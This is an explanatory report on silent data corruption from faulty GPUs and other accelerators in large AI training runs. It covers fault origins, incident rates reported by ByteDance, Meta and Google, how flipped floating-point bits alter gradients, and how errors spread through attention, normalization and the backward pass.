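# Silent data corruption and hardware faults in AI training

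## What is silent data corruption, and how can it enter a training run?

Silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong result from computer hardware that raises no error signal. A processor multiplies, adds or copies a number incorrectly, and the program continues with the wrong value. This is rare enough to ignore in everyday computing. But training a large AI model uses thousands of processors for weeks or months on one shared calculation, and a defect in any one of them can affect the result.

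*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such defect in a GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip that does most AI training, at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The researchers repeated a matrix multiplication about 920,000 times, and the GPU nearly always returned the correct result, −8.58 × 10²⁰. The wrong results were all either near zero, large with the wrong sign, or infinite. The researchers also used the GPU to run nanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models, 50 times under identical settings. In one run the loss, which measures the model's error, diverged, as happens once wrong values have entered the model's weights. The other 49 runs looked normal.

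### What happens in a training step

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that uses adjustable numbers called weights. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training repeats one cycle, called a step, many thousands of times.

A step begins with the forward pass. The model takes a batch of text and turns it, layer by layer, into predictions of what comes next. The intermediate values that pass from layer to layer are called activations. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which takes up between 43% and 97% of execution time in language-model workloads according to figures that Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, cite. A comparison of the predictions with the real text then gives a single number, the loss. The backward pass works from the loss back through the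 layers and computes a gradient for each weight: how strongly, and in which direction, the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. Last comes the optimizer, which moves every weight a little way against its gradient. In the simplest form,

w_new = w_old − η · g

where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. Common optimizers such as AdamW also keep running averages based on past gradients. These averages, the optimizer state, carry over from one step to the next, just as the weights do.

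How long an error can last depends on what carries over. Activations exist for one step only. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, draw the line there: training consumes a corrupted activation and discards it, whereas a corrupted weight gradient goes straight into the parameters and stays. (The corrupted activation may still distort that step's gradients before it disappears.)

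No single GPU could train a large model in a reasonable time. Meta used up to 16,000 of them for the largest version of its Llama 3 model. Engineers spread one copy of the model over several GPUs and then run many copies side by side. These copies are data-parallel replicas: they hold the same weights but process different data in the same step. Before the optimizer acts, the machines average the replicas' gradients in an operation called all-reduce:

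g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Every replica applies this same average and so starts the next step with the same weights as all the others.

All-reduce also spreads one replica's error to all the others. If one replica's gradient is wrong by δ, the average over N replicas is wrong by δ/N, and every replica applies that average. Dividing by N shrinks the error, but an error of 10²⁰ would still be enormous after the division. Comparing the replicas' weights afterwards would not reveal the error, because they all contain it. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, warned in a 2024 talk that wrong results from one chip can "spread and infect the entire training system". *ML Accelerator Reliability* (Deutsch, Ulitzsch and colleagues, 2025) quotes this warning to distinguish training from ordinary use of a model. A fault during training may spoil the model itself rather than a single answer.

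The job also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and optimizer state from which training can resume after a failure. If a silent error has already altered the weights, the checkpoint contains the altered weights, and training restarted from it will use them.

### How a chip stores a number

Chips store most of the numbers in training in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation. A floating-point number has three parts: a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that holds the significant digits. A common format for training is bfloat16, which has 16 bits. With s, e and m for the three parts read as whole numbers, an ordinary bfloat16 value is

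(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/128)

The closest that bfloat16 can come to π is 3.140625, which looks like this:

| Part | Number of bits | Stored bits | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign (s) | 1 | 0 | positive |
| Exponent (e) | 8 | 10000000, or 128 | 2^(128 − 127) = 2 |
| Mantissa (m) | 7 | 1001001, or 73 | 1 + 73/128 = 1.5703125 |

The format's eight exponent bits let it represent magnitudes up to about 3 × 10³⁸, so a number like −8.58 × 10²⁰ fits easily. With only seven mantissa bits, its precision is between two and three decimal digits. An exponent of all ones marks either infinity or NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined result such as infinity minus infinity. Almost any arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, so NaNs spread through a computation.

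The size of an error therefore depends on which bit is wrong. A wrong mantissa bit changes a value by at most half, and usually by much less, while a single wrong exponent bit can turn 3.140625 into 205,824. Because bfloat16 has low precision, nearly every operation rounds its result, and a hardware error no larger than the rounding error is hard to distinguish from it.

### Faults that stop the job and faults that do not

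The Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-center hardware, distinguishes four outcomes of a hardware fault (described in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A fault is benign if the program's output is still correct. It is corrected if the hardware detects and repairs the damage. If the hardware detects the damage but cannot repair it, the result is a detected unrecoverable error. The fourth outcome is silent data corruption, where the output is wrong and the hardware gives no indication of it.

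A fault that crashes the job or that the hardware reports is a fail-stop fault. Such faults can leave thousands of GPUs idle until the job restarts from a checkpoint, but operators learn of them at once. A silent fault produces no crash or error report when it occurs, so operators have no reason to stop the job. It can still cause a crash later. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance case in which a faulty GPU corrupted an intermediate array. The program failed several operations later with an error about mismatched sizes, even though the code at the point of the crash was correct.

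Tung and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, simulated a data-center GPU down to its logic gates, fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, and ran short test programs on it. Over many such combinations of defect and program, they counted about 25,000 cases of silent corruption and 28,000 in which the hardware flagged an error or the program hung, so nearly half of the harmful cases were silent. They examined some 600 million wrong values from the silent cases. Only 1% were NaN or infinity, the two values that software checks can easily detect. About 51% were zeros, and 48% were other ordinary-looking numbers. The share of zeros partly reflects the set-up, since the output memory started out as zeros and some defects prevented the chip from writing to it. NaN and infinity are rare for a more general reason, which is that they require every exponent bit to be one, and few errors produce that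 pattern from a typical value.

### Where the faults come from

A transient fault is a one-off error on healthy hardware, so the next calculation comes out right. The standard example is a particle strike, in which cosmic or other radiation hits the chip and flips a bit. Altenbernd and colleagues note that such strikes rarely cause silent corruption on the ground, but that proposals for data centers in space could make them more important.

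A permanent fault is a lasting defect in the chip. Some permanent faults corrupt every calculation that passes through them. Others produce errors only under some inputs or conditions, and engineers then call the fault intermittent. From the outside an intermittent fault can look just like a transient one: something goes wrong once, somebody repeats the calculation, and the result is fine. The chip is still defective. (Usage varies. A July 2025 engineering post by Meta applies the word "transient" to faults that depend on load or temperature, which would count as intermittent here.)

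Permanent faults begin in several ways. Some chips leave the factory with a defect that the manufacturer's tests fail to catch. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, reports that these "test escapes" are at least ten times as common as the industry's targets allow, across all types of computing chip in data centers. Other chips are only weak when they ship, and *ITHICA* (2026), a paper on checking processors for defects, describes how these fail within the first weeks to months of use. Ageing causes later faults, as transistors drift away from their original behavior and electric current slowly displaces the metal in the chip's wiring (electromigration). Design bugs are a separate class because they affect most or all chips in a batch. Two chips with the same bug may give the same wrong answer,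 so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error.

Many physical defects make part of a chip's circuit slightly too slow. Each signal has to settle before the clock tick at which the next part of the circuit stores it, and designers leave some spare time for this. If a degraded transistor or connection uses up that time, the signal arrives late and the circuit stores the wrong bit. Tyagi and colleagues explain that such marginal timing tends to cause errors only at certain voltages or clock frequencies. Errors also depend on the data, because not every input sends a changing signal through the slow part. This would fit the behavior of the ByteDance GPU, which made mistakes only when the numbers in the matrices fell within certain ranges.

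For AI training, the evidence points mainly to lasting defects. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), an early study of real faulty machines, attributes most of the corruption in large training runs to latent defects that act only under certain conditions or after enough stress. Lei and colleagues reproduced all 18 incidents their detection system caught, each on the GPU responsible, although the wait between errors ranged from seconds to days. One GPU passed every offline test straight after a reboot but was corrupting data again a month later. These incidents are somewhat biased toward lasting defects because part of the system checked only a sample of the calculations, so it was more likely to catch a chip that errs repeatedly than a single error from a particle strike. Still, reproducing all 18 would be unlikely if transient faults were the main cause.

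The role of ageing is less settled. Zheng and colleagues traced ByteDance's confirmed cases and found that 25% surfaced in testing before deployment, another 25% within two months, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. They conclude that the cause is cumulative degradation rather than manufacturing defects. The chip vendor supports this conclusion, having found that heavy computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits. Degradation is a persuasive explanation for the late cases, but factory defects and early-life failures would explain the half that appeared before deployment or in the first two months at least as well.

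### Why error-correcting memory does not catch these errors

Data-center chips have a well-established defense against flipped bits, called error-correcting code (ECC). When the memory stores a value, it also stores a few check bits computed from that value. When it reads the value back, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. The usual version can repair one flipped bit and detect, but not repair, two.

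Error-correcting code (ECC) memory checks only that data comes out as it went in. If an arithmetic unit multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the memory computes valid check bits for the incorrect product and stores it. Lei and colleagues traced one fault at ByteDance to the matrix-multiplication circuits of a single execution unit, one of the many small processors inside a GPU. Given the same inputs, the general-purpose circuits in that unit returned the right results. No memory check could have detected this fault. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found no relation between a GPU's count of ECC errors and its silent corruptions, and nothing unusual in its temperature or clock speed.

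Memory may also cause silent corruption, even though error-correcting code (ECC) protects it. Zheng and colleagues rule it out because of that protection, but Lei and colleagues, at the same company, found a GPU whose memory flipped one bit in a stored number without triggering ECC. ECC should correct a single flipped bit, so Lei and colleagues suspect that the ECC mechanism itself had failed. They found no corruption from communication between machines, where several layers of checks protect the data.

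Arithmetic lacks comparable protection largely because it would be expensive. The general way to check a calculation is to repeat it. According to Tung and colleagues, detecting an error this way takes twice the computation, and correcting it by majority vote takes three times. Few organizations would pay for that much extra computation when a training run already costs millions of dollars.

### From Facebook's processors to AI clusters

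The problem came to wide attention in 2021, in ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than AI chips. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) described a Facebook system that decompressed stored files on request. The system calculated each file's size before decompressing it, and one machine sometimes gave a size of zero for a file that was not empty. The system then skipped the file, and files went missing from the database. The machine's logs showed no errors. After a long search, engineers found that core 59 computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it correctly computed that of 1.1⁵² as 142. To find the faulty instruction, they had to cut some 430,000 lines of machine-level code down to 60. Tests across hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines eventually found hundreds of CPUs with silent errors.

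Google published similar findings the same year. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few faulty cores, which it called "mercurial", per several thousand machines. It also argued that most programs assume a processor either works or stops, that this was never entirely true, and that smaller and more complex chips were making the problem more apparent. Because a defect may affect only one component of a core, a small change to a program can make the program much more or much less reliable on the same machine.

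Slightly different weights in a language model may not draw complaints the way missing files in a database eventually do. Google reported that silent corruption disrupted the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Such faults raise three questions for AI. The first is whether they can change what a model learns. Training is already noisy and may well absorb an isolated error, but a defective chip can repeat its error for weeks. The second is whether they can make a model's behavior irreproducible, so that the same code and data produce a different model the next time. The third is whether they can defeat a training audit, in which someone other than the trainer checks that a model came from the declared data, code and procedure. An auditor who repeats part of a run and gets different numbers would need to know whether the trainer cheated or a chip miscalculated.

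## How often does silent corruption happen in large training runs?

Silent corruption is rare on any one chip but close to certain in a large training run. The most complete count, from ByteDance, works out to one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour), and a job on 16,000 GPUs uses that many in about five days. Some companies count interrupted jobs, while others count defective chips or corrupted steps, so few published figures can be compared without conversion.

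### Counts from production fleets

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the most detailed public record of a single run. It covers 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, during which the job stopped 466 times. Operators had planned 47 of these stops, for work such as firmware upgrades. The paper attributes six of the other 419 to silent data corruption, which it lists as a "suspected" hardware issue rather than a confirmed one. The paper counts only interruptions, so its figure excludes any corruption that left the job running.

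Google's figure of one event every week or two is a forecast for training at Gemini's scale. *Gemini* (2023) doesn't report how many events occurred or how many chips were used. The largest Gemini model trained on multiple pods in different data centers, each with 4,096 TPUs, Google's own AI chips. With two pods, the smallest number that fits this description, one event every week or two would mean one per 1.4 to 2.8 million chip-hours. With more pods, the rate per chip would be lower.

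Two years later, Google published a rate per training step instead. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google's training system immediately repeated any step with suspicious metrics. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption. The system therefore detected corruption in about 0.015% of all steps, or one in 6,700. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would contain about 15 such steps. Far fewer than 15 defective chips could be responsible, since one chip can corrupt several steps before engineers remove it.

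Meta reported in a July 2025 engineering post that about one device in a thousand has a fault that causes silent corruption, compared with one in a million for the older problem of radiation flipping bits. At that rate, a cluster the size of Llama 3's would have about 16 defective GPUs. The post gives no time period, so the figure could describe a year of use or a chip's whole life.

ByteDance's count is the most informative because the company looked for errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Lei and colleagues ran a detection system called AEGIS, which checks calculations during training and reports an error only after an exact comparison confirms it. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three showed up as training failures, such as a NaN loss, so operators would have missed the other 15 without AEGIS.

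Zheng and colleagues cite a much larger ByteDance figure alongside Meta's and Google's figures for silent corruption: 6,096 "implicit errors" in the company's clusters over three months. An implicit error is an anomaly, such as a loss spike, in which training continues but behaves incorrectly. Software bugs and unstable training settings can also cause these errors, so 6,096 is not a count of hardware faults.

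### From counts to a rate

Dividing 35 million GPU-hours by 18 gives one incident per 1.9 million. Applied to Llama 3, the calculation is:

16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours ≈ 21.2 million GPU-hours

21.2 million ÷ 1.94 million ≈ 11 incidents

Meta reported six interruptions from silent data corruption. The two companies counted different events, so the lower figure doesn't show that Meta's GPUs were nearly twice as reliable. Meta counted interruptions, whereas ByteDance counted every error that its system confirmed, most of which interrupted nothing. ByteDance had three visible failures in 35 million GPU-hours, which would correspond to only about two in a run of Llama 3's size, so Meta's six looks high by that comparison.

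ByteDance's rate also changed over time. AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, which Lei and colleagues attribute to the removal of defective GPUs. If each half contained half of the GPU-hours, the rate fell from one incident per 1.3 million to one per 3.5 million. Llama 3's run would have had about 16 incidents at the earlier rate and six at the later one. The second figure matches Meta's count, probably by coincidence, but the difference between the two shows how much the expected number depends on how thoroughly a company has already removed defective GPUs. ByteDance had also put every GPU through strict stress tests before training, so its rate includes only defects that those tests missed.

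Chance could also contribute to the gap because the numbers are small. If both fleets had the same underlying rate of countable events and the events were independent, a gap this large in Meta's favor would appear about one time in seven.

Meta's figure of one device in a thousand is hard to compare with ByteDance's 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, because Lei and colleagues do not say how many GPUs were in the fleet. They mention training jobs on around 10,000 GPUs. If a single pool of that size had supplied all the GPU-hours, the deployment would have lasted about five months and 1.3 in a thousand GPUs would have been faulty. The share would be lower if the pool were larger.

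So the figures agree only roughly, but they do support an estimate of somewhere between a few and a few dozen incidents in a run like Llama 3's. Larger jobs should expect more. The average time between incidents is

T = H / N

where H is the number of GPU-hours per incident and N the number of GPUs. With ByteDance's H of 1.94 million, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have an incident about every 19 hours.

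### What was wrong with the defective GPUs

Zheng and colleagues studied 23 ByteDance GPUs with confirmed silent corruption. Ten had failed numerical checks in offline tests that used real training workloads. The other 13 were found during live training, when the job crashed or behaved so oddly that engineers stopped it. Most of the AEGIS incidents, by contrast, had no visible symptoms. The difference is probably because AEGIS checked calculations continuously, while the live-training cases were found after something visibly went wrong.

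For each chip, the researchers recorded the kernel in which they first detected an error. (A kernel is a program that performs one operation on a GPU.) Their percentages correspond to these numbers of chips:

| Kernel | What it does | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GEMM | General matrix multiplication | 4 |
| InplaceMoE | Mixture-of-experts layers, which send each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks | 4 |
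| FlashAttention | Attention, which relates the words of a text to one another | 3 |
| RMSNorm | Rescales the values in a layer | 2 |
| InplaceLinear | Linear layers | 2 |
| Scatter | Writes values to scattered places in memory | 2 |
| Mean | Averages values | 2 |
| Fused kernel | Several operations combined | 2 |
| Internal kernel | ByteDance's own code | 2 |

Errors appeared even in operations as simple as taking an average, so checking only matrix multiplication would miss some of these chips.

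The team then tested several number formats on the four chips that had failed in general matrix multiplication. Two failed in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic on the GPU's general-purpose cores, and in two of the four formats tested on its tensor cores, the circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication. A third failed only in 32-bit arithmetic and the fourth only in 64-bit. All four gave correct results in bfloat16, the format that training uses most. Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger and contain more transistors. That is plausible, but four chips are too few to establish it. The GPU whose fault Lei and colleagues traced to its matrix circuits does not fit the pattern, since its errors were in bfloat16.

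Defective chips also differ widely in how often they err. Zheng and colleagues replayed the workload that had first flagged each chip and measured the share of replays that gave a wrong result. The share ranged from 0.000001%, or one replay in 100 million, to 100%. The size of the errors varied too. In 32-bit matrix multiplication, one chip was wrong only when the inputs fell within certain ranges, and then by less than 0.001, while another produced errors in the thousands. The second chip also got every 64-bit result wrong and took 50 times as long as normal to compute it.

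A fleet's age affects how many of its chips silently corrupt data, since about 40% of ByteDance's cases surfaced only around a year after deployment. Llama 3's 54-day record covers a small part of a chip's life, and the count might have been different for the same GPUs a year later. Zheng and colleagues also found that once a GPU begins to corrupt data, its error rate usually rises, so a chip may make occasional errors for some time before anyone confirms a fault.

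In the meantime, the memory-error counts, temperatures, performance counters, device status registers and the processor's own error reports all looked normal. Operators therefore have to check the results of calculations to count defective GPUs, rather than search their logs.

### Failures that stop the job are far more common

Silent corruption accounted for six of Llama 3's 419 unexpected interruptions, or 1.4%. Faulty GPUs caused 148 and errors in the GPUs' main memory another 72. Software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables 35. The job stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours, yet automated systems dealt with almost all of these failures, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. (Zheng and colleagues quote Meta's rate as one hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure comes from dividing the 54 days by all 466 interruptions, including planned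 stops and software bugs. Counting only the 78% of unexpected interruptions that Meta blamed on hardware gives about one every four hours.)

Earlier and smaller runs had similar trouble. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, collects figures for two language models from 2022, BLOOM and Meta's OPT-175B. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on recovering from interruptions, cites Meta's average for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. Converting all of them to GPU-hours per interruption makes it possible to compare jobs of different sizes:

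| Job | GPUs | Reported failures | GPU-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 32,000–65,000 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | Over 40 interruptions in two weeks | Under 8,400 |
| Meta's 1,024-GPU jobs | 1,024 | One failure every 7.9 hours | 8,100 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | 51,000 |

The comparison is rough because the BLOOM figure includes only GPU failures, while the others include more kinds of failure. But even the lowest of these rates is about 30 times the rate of silent incidents at ByteDance.

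The most recent figures come from Prometheus, a Meta cluster in Ohio with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) reports that training runs there for Meta's Muse Wonder models averaged about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the average to more than 54,000. That is close to the Llama 3 figure, so the interruption rate per GPU has stayed about the same as clusters have grown. At 47,000 GPU-hours, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes if each failure halted the whole job. Meta still spent more than 85% of the time in pre-training, the main phase of training, on useful work.

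One way to achieve this is to keep spare GPUs running. ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta* (2026), a Russian trade-press summary of a report in The Register, describes how Meta does this in its Prometheus cluster. In each group of 72 GPUs, 64 do the work and eight stand by to replace any that fail. The spares make up 11% of the cluster, or about 110,000 GPUs if Meta keeps the same proportion when Prometheus reaches its planned size of one million. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a much smaller run, on 480 GPUs, that had hardware trouble almost every week. The team kept four spare machines beside the 60 in use.

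ServerNews also reports that Prometheus's interruption rate fell within a year from about 1,000 a day per 8,000 GPUs to about 11. The later rate is about one per 17,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times the rate Lee and colleagues report for Muse Wonder. The two figures presumably cover different periods or different kinds of interruption.

Operators can swap in a spare GPU after a fail-stop fault because they know which chip failed. With silent corruption, someone must first notice the error and trace it to a particular GPU, so six silent faults can take more engineering time than their share of the interruptions suggests. Zheng and colleagues report that engineers at ByteDance often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspected the hardware.

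### Why most of the counts are lower bounds

The AEGIS count is a lower bound. AEGIS ran one of its two types of check on only a sample of operations to save computing time, and it did not monitor every part of the model. ByteDance's other checks found one more defective GPU, whose errors occurred in an unmonitored part. Another GPU set off six warnings in a month, but the offline diagnostic tools could not reproduce the fault. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that further errors may have gone undetected.

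Google's measurement for Gemini 2.5 is also a lower bound on corrupted steps. The system repeated a step only if its metrics looked suspicious, so it would have missed small errors that left the metrics looking normal. Zheng and colleagues had identified 40 defective GPUs by the time they submitted their paper, but their diagnosis system starts only after a visible anomaly, so it would miss a GPU that never causes one.

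Meta's count of six interruptions is more likely too low than too high, because it leaves out errors that did not stop the job and may leave out crashes that engineers blamed on something else. For example, a crash like ByteDance's error about mismatched sizes could be among the 54 interruptions that Meta listed as software bugs. But Meta only suspected silent corruption in the six cases, so some may have had another cause. Google's "every week or two" and Meta's one device in a thousand are general estimates, and it is unclear whether they are too high or too low.

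Nobody can correct these figures by adding the undetected faults, because there is no independent record of them. Finding a silent error generally means repeating the calculation, and even a great many repetitions may not be enough. If a defective chip errs with probability p each time it runs a workload, its chance of passing n runs without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The rarest faults that Zheng and colleagues measured had a one in 100 million chance of causing an error in each run. A chip with such a fault would pass a million runs 99% of the time. A clean test result therefore puts an upper limit on how often a chip errs under the tested conditions, but it cannot show that the chip is sound.

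The same problem affects claims about how many faults a detection method catches. Zheng and colleagues report that their system covers 100% of the defective GPUs in production, but this counts only GPUs already confirmed as defective. When they injected errors, and so knew the true number, the system caught 91%. That gives some idea of the share it misses, although injected errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

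There is some evidence that ByteDance did not miss an enormous number of faults. During the AEGIS deployment, Lei and colleagues periodically repeated whole training tasks under settings that should give identical results on healthy hardware, and the losses matched each time. A GPU that made frequent errors would probably have caused a mismatch, but one that erred every few days, as some of the confirmed faulty GPUs did, could easily have made no errors during the test.

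## How does one wrong number move through a training step?

Most wrong numbers have little effect on the finished model. Many are too small to matter, and some routine operations in training happen to shrink large errors. The harmful errors are mostly large ones in the gradients, because the optimizer uses gradients to update the weights and can carry the errors in its running averages for thousands of steps.

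### What a flipped bit does to a gradient

The simplest error is one flipped bit. The exponent of a bfloat16 number is a binary whole number in which bit j, counting from zero at the right, is worth 2^j. If that bit flips from 0 to 1, the exponent grows by 2^j, which multiplies the value by

2^(2^j)

A flip from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor. A gradient of 0.001, for example, has a stored exponent of 117, or 01110101 in binary. Single flips change it as follows:

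| Flipped bit | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 → 1 | −0.001 |
| Exponent bit 7 | 0 → 1 | 3.4 × 10³⁵ |
| Exponent bit 6 | 1 → 0 | 5.4 × 10⁻²³ |
| Exponent bit 5 | 1 → 0 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Exponent bit 4 | 1 → 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Exponent bit 3 | 0 → 1 | 0.256 |
| Exponent bit 2 | 1 → 0 | 0.00006 |
| Exponent bit 1 | 0 → 1 | 0.004 |
| Exponent bit 0 | 1 → 0 | 0.0005 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0 → 1 | 0.0015 |
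| Lowest mantissa bit | 1 → 0 | 0.00099 |

Only three of the 16 possible flips more than double the gradient. The lowest mantissa bit changes it by less than 1%.

The effect of flipping the top exponent bit depends on the original number. This bit is 0 for any value below 2, so flipping it makes the value enormous, or turns it into infinity or NaN if it was between 1 and 2. For values of 2 or more, the bit is 1, and flipping it reduces the value to almost zero. Most gradients are far below 1, so a flip in this bit usually makes them enormous.

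To measure which bits matter in practice, Altenbernd and colleagues trained a language model with 60 million weights for 1,000 steps on a single GPU. In one step out of ten, on average, they flipped a chosen bit in the numbers entering some of the matrix multiplications. Flipping exponent bit 3 or 4, which changes a value by a factor of 256 or 65,536, raised the model's loss on text it had not trained on. Flipping bit 5, 6 or 7 led to NaN. Flipping the sign bit, a mantissa bit or one of the lowest three exponent bits had no noticeable effect on the loss.

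Real defects often flip more than one bit. In gate-level simulations by Tung and colleagues, single-bit flips accounted for less than 40% of the wrong values that were not zero, infinite or NaN. For ordinary processors, they cite a single-bit share of 72% to 98% from Alibaba's data centers. When several exponent bits flip at once, their factors multiply, so the flips may reinforce or partly cancel each other. The simulated defects flipped low bits more often than high ones. They flipped exponent bits, where flips are most dangerous, least often, which the researchers attribute to the simpler circuits that handle exponents.

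The number of wrong values depends on where the defect is. Tung and colleagues found that a defect in the control logic, which schedules work on the chip, often corrupted 20% to 75% of an execution unit's output, mostly by leaving zeros. A defect in the arithmetic circuits usually corrupted fewer values. Large blocks of zeros could do more damage, but a few zeros are probably harmless. Dropout, a training technique, deliberately sets random activations to zero, and a zero in place of one replica's gradient hardly changes an average over many replicas.

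### How errors spread and shrink in the forward pass

One faulty multiplication puts a single wrong number in a large matrix. The next matrix multiplication combines that number with many others, which spreads the error. How far it spreads depends on the operation.

For each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with the keys to get scores, and uses the scores to decide how much of each value to pass on. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of a query, the calculation is

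attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For a row with scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the weight on token i is

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Liang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ATTNChecker*, traced how errors move through this calculation in four small language models: BERT, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and RoBERTa. They replaced one number at a time with infinity, NaN or a very large finite value, and recorded which later numbers were wrong:

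| Location of the first error | Scores | Weights after softmax | Final output of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One row | One row | One row |
| Key | One column | Many rows and columns | Many rows and columns |
| Value | None | None | Many rows and columns |
| Score | One number | One row | One row |

A wrong query affects only its own token, while a wrong key affects a column of attention scores, one for each token that attends to it. Softmax then divides each row by its total, so one wrong score alters the whole row.

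Infinity and NaN usually ruined the step, making the loss NaN in 55% to 100% of cases depending on the model and the location. The rates were lowest for errors in the scores of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, probably because these models discard about half of their scores, those for words that come later in the text. Very large finite numbers were less destructive, and their location mattered more. They made the loss NaN in 10% to 54% of cases in queries and keys, compared with 1% to 6% in values, probably because the model multiplies queries by keys, and the product of a very large number and an ordinary one can overflow to infinity.

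If nothing overflows, softmax limits the size of the error. A wrong score of 10²⁰ gives one token a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0, so no weight is off by more than 1. But the attention output then comes entirely from that token, which may be the wrong one.

Normalization layers have a similar effect. A common type, RMSNorm, divides a token's activations by their root mean square:

xᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_n²) / n)

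Suppose a token has 1,024 activations of about 1, and an error turns one of them into a million. The root mean square is then 31,250. The layer divides every activation by this value, which reduces the wrong one to 32 but also shrinks the other 1,023 to about 0.00003, erasing nearly everything else the model had computed about that token.

Residual connections keep errors alive for longer. Each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it:

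x_next = x + f(x)

An error in f(x) stays in the sum x + f(x) and reaches all later layers. The sum also contains the correct input x, so a modest error makes up only a small part of the total.

### Why faults in queries and keys last longest

An error that barely changes the loss may still affect training. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, tested this on two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and NanoChat-GPT-124M. They injected faults into one component of one layer at a time, and did the same for the corresponding gradients in the backward pass. In 1% of steps, they chose 100,000 numbers in the component's output and flipped four random bits in each. After 800 to 950 steps, they compared the loss with a fault-free run's.

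The researchers recorded the largest gap in loss at any step and the gap that remained at the end. Repeated fault-free runs also differed from one another, by less than 0.0005 at the end, so the researchers expressed each gap as a multiple of this normal variation.

Among forward-pass faults, those in queries and keys had only a modest immediate effect on the loss but left the largest gap in loss at the end of training. Faults in the values, the layer's feed-forward part (the MLP) or the layer's final output raised the loss more at first, but this increase mostly faded as training continued. The loss was sensitive to faults in the normalization layers' outputs both immediately and at the end of training. In further tests on SmolLM2, the pattern was the same when the researchers injected faults a tenth as often, chose a different layer, or corrupted 1% of each component's numbers instead of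 a fixed 100,000.

Xia and colleagues attribute the result to softmax hiding these errors. The output of attention looks plausible, but the model has attended to the wrong tokens, and the gradients are based on that mistake. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why later fault-free steps repair the damage from the other components so much better. The runs were also short, so "final" means after several hundred steps rather than at the end of a full training run.

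The test was harsher than most real faults. If all 16 bits were equally likely to flip, about 96% of the corrupted numbers had at least one wrong exponent bit, but in Tung and colleagues' simulations, faults affected exponent bits the least.

*ATTNChecker* found that very large errors in queries and keys were among the most likely to make the loss NaN. This appears to conflict with the results of Xia and colleagues, but they measured how far the loss moved when it remained an ordinary number. An error in a query can overflow and stop training, or it can pass through softmax and damage training more slowly.

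### Why the backward pass is more sensitive

In the backward pass, each layer receives an error signal δ from the layer after it and uses it in two matrix multiplications. With x as the layer's input and W as its weights, these are

gradient for the weights = xᵀ · δ

signal for the previous layer = δ · Wᵀ

A mistake in the first product affects the weights of one layer. A mistake in the second passes to all the earlier layers and can distort their weight gradients too. The model has already computed the loss for the current step, so either mistake can affect the loss only in later steps.

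Altenbernd and colleagues compared the two passes by corrupting one matrix-multiplication program at a time, five in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass. Forward faults sometimes caused a small spike in the loss, which disappeared immediately. In one case the attention scores reached 3 × 10²⁰, but the lasting damage was slight. Nearly all the lasting increases in loss came from the backward pass. The difference was also clear in the gradient norm, a measure of the overall size of the gradients:

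‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + g₃² + …)

The norm was normally about 2. Some backward faults raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity, while no forward fault had this effect. The error's location on the GPU hardly mattered. When the researchers moved one of the harmful backward faults around the chip, the final loss stayed within a narrow range.

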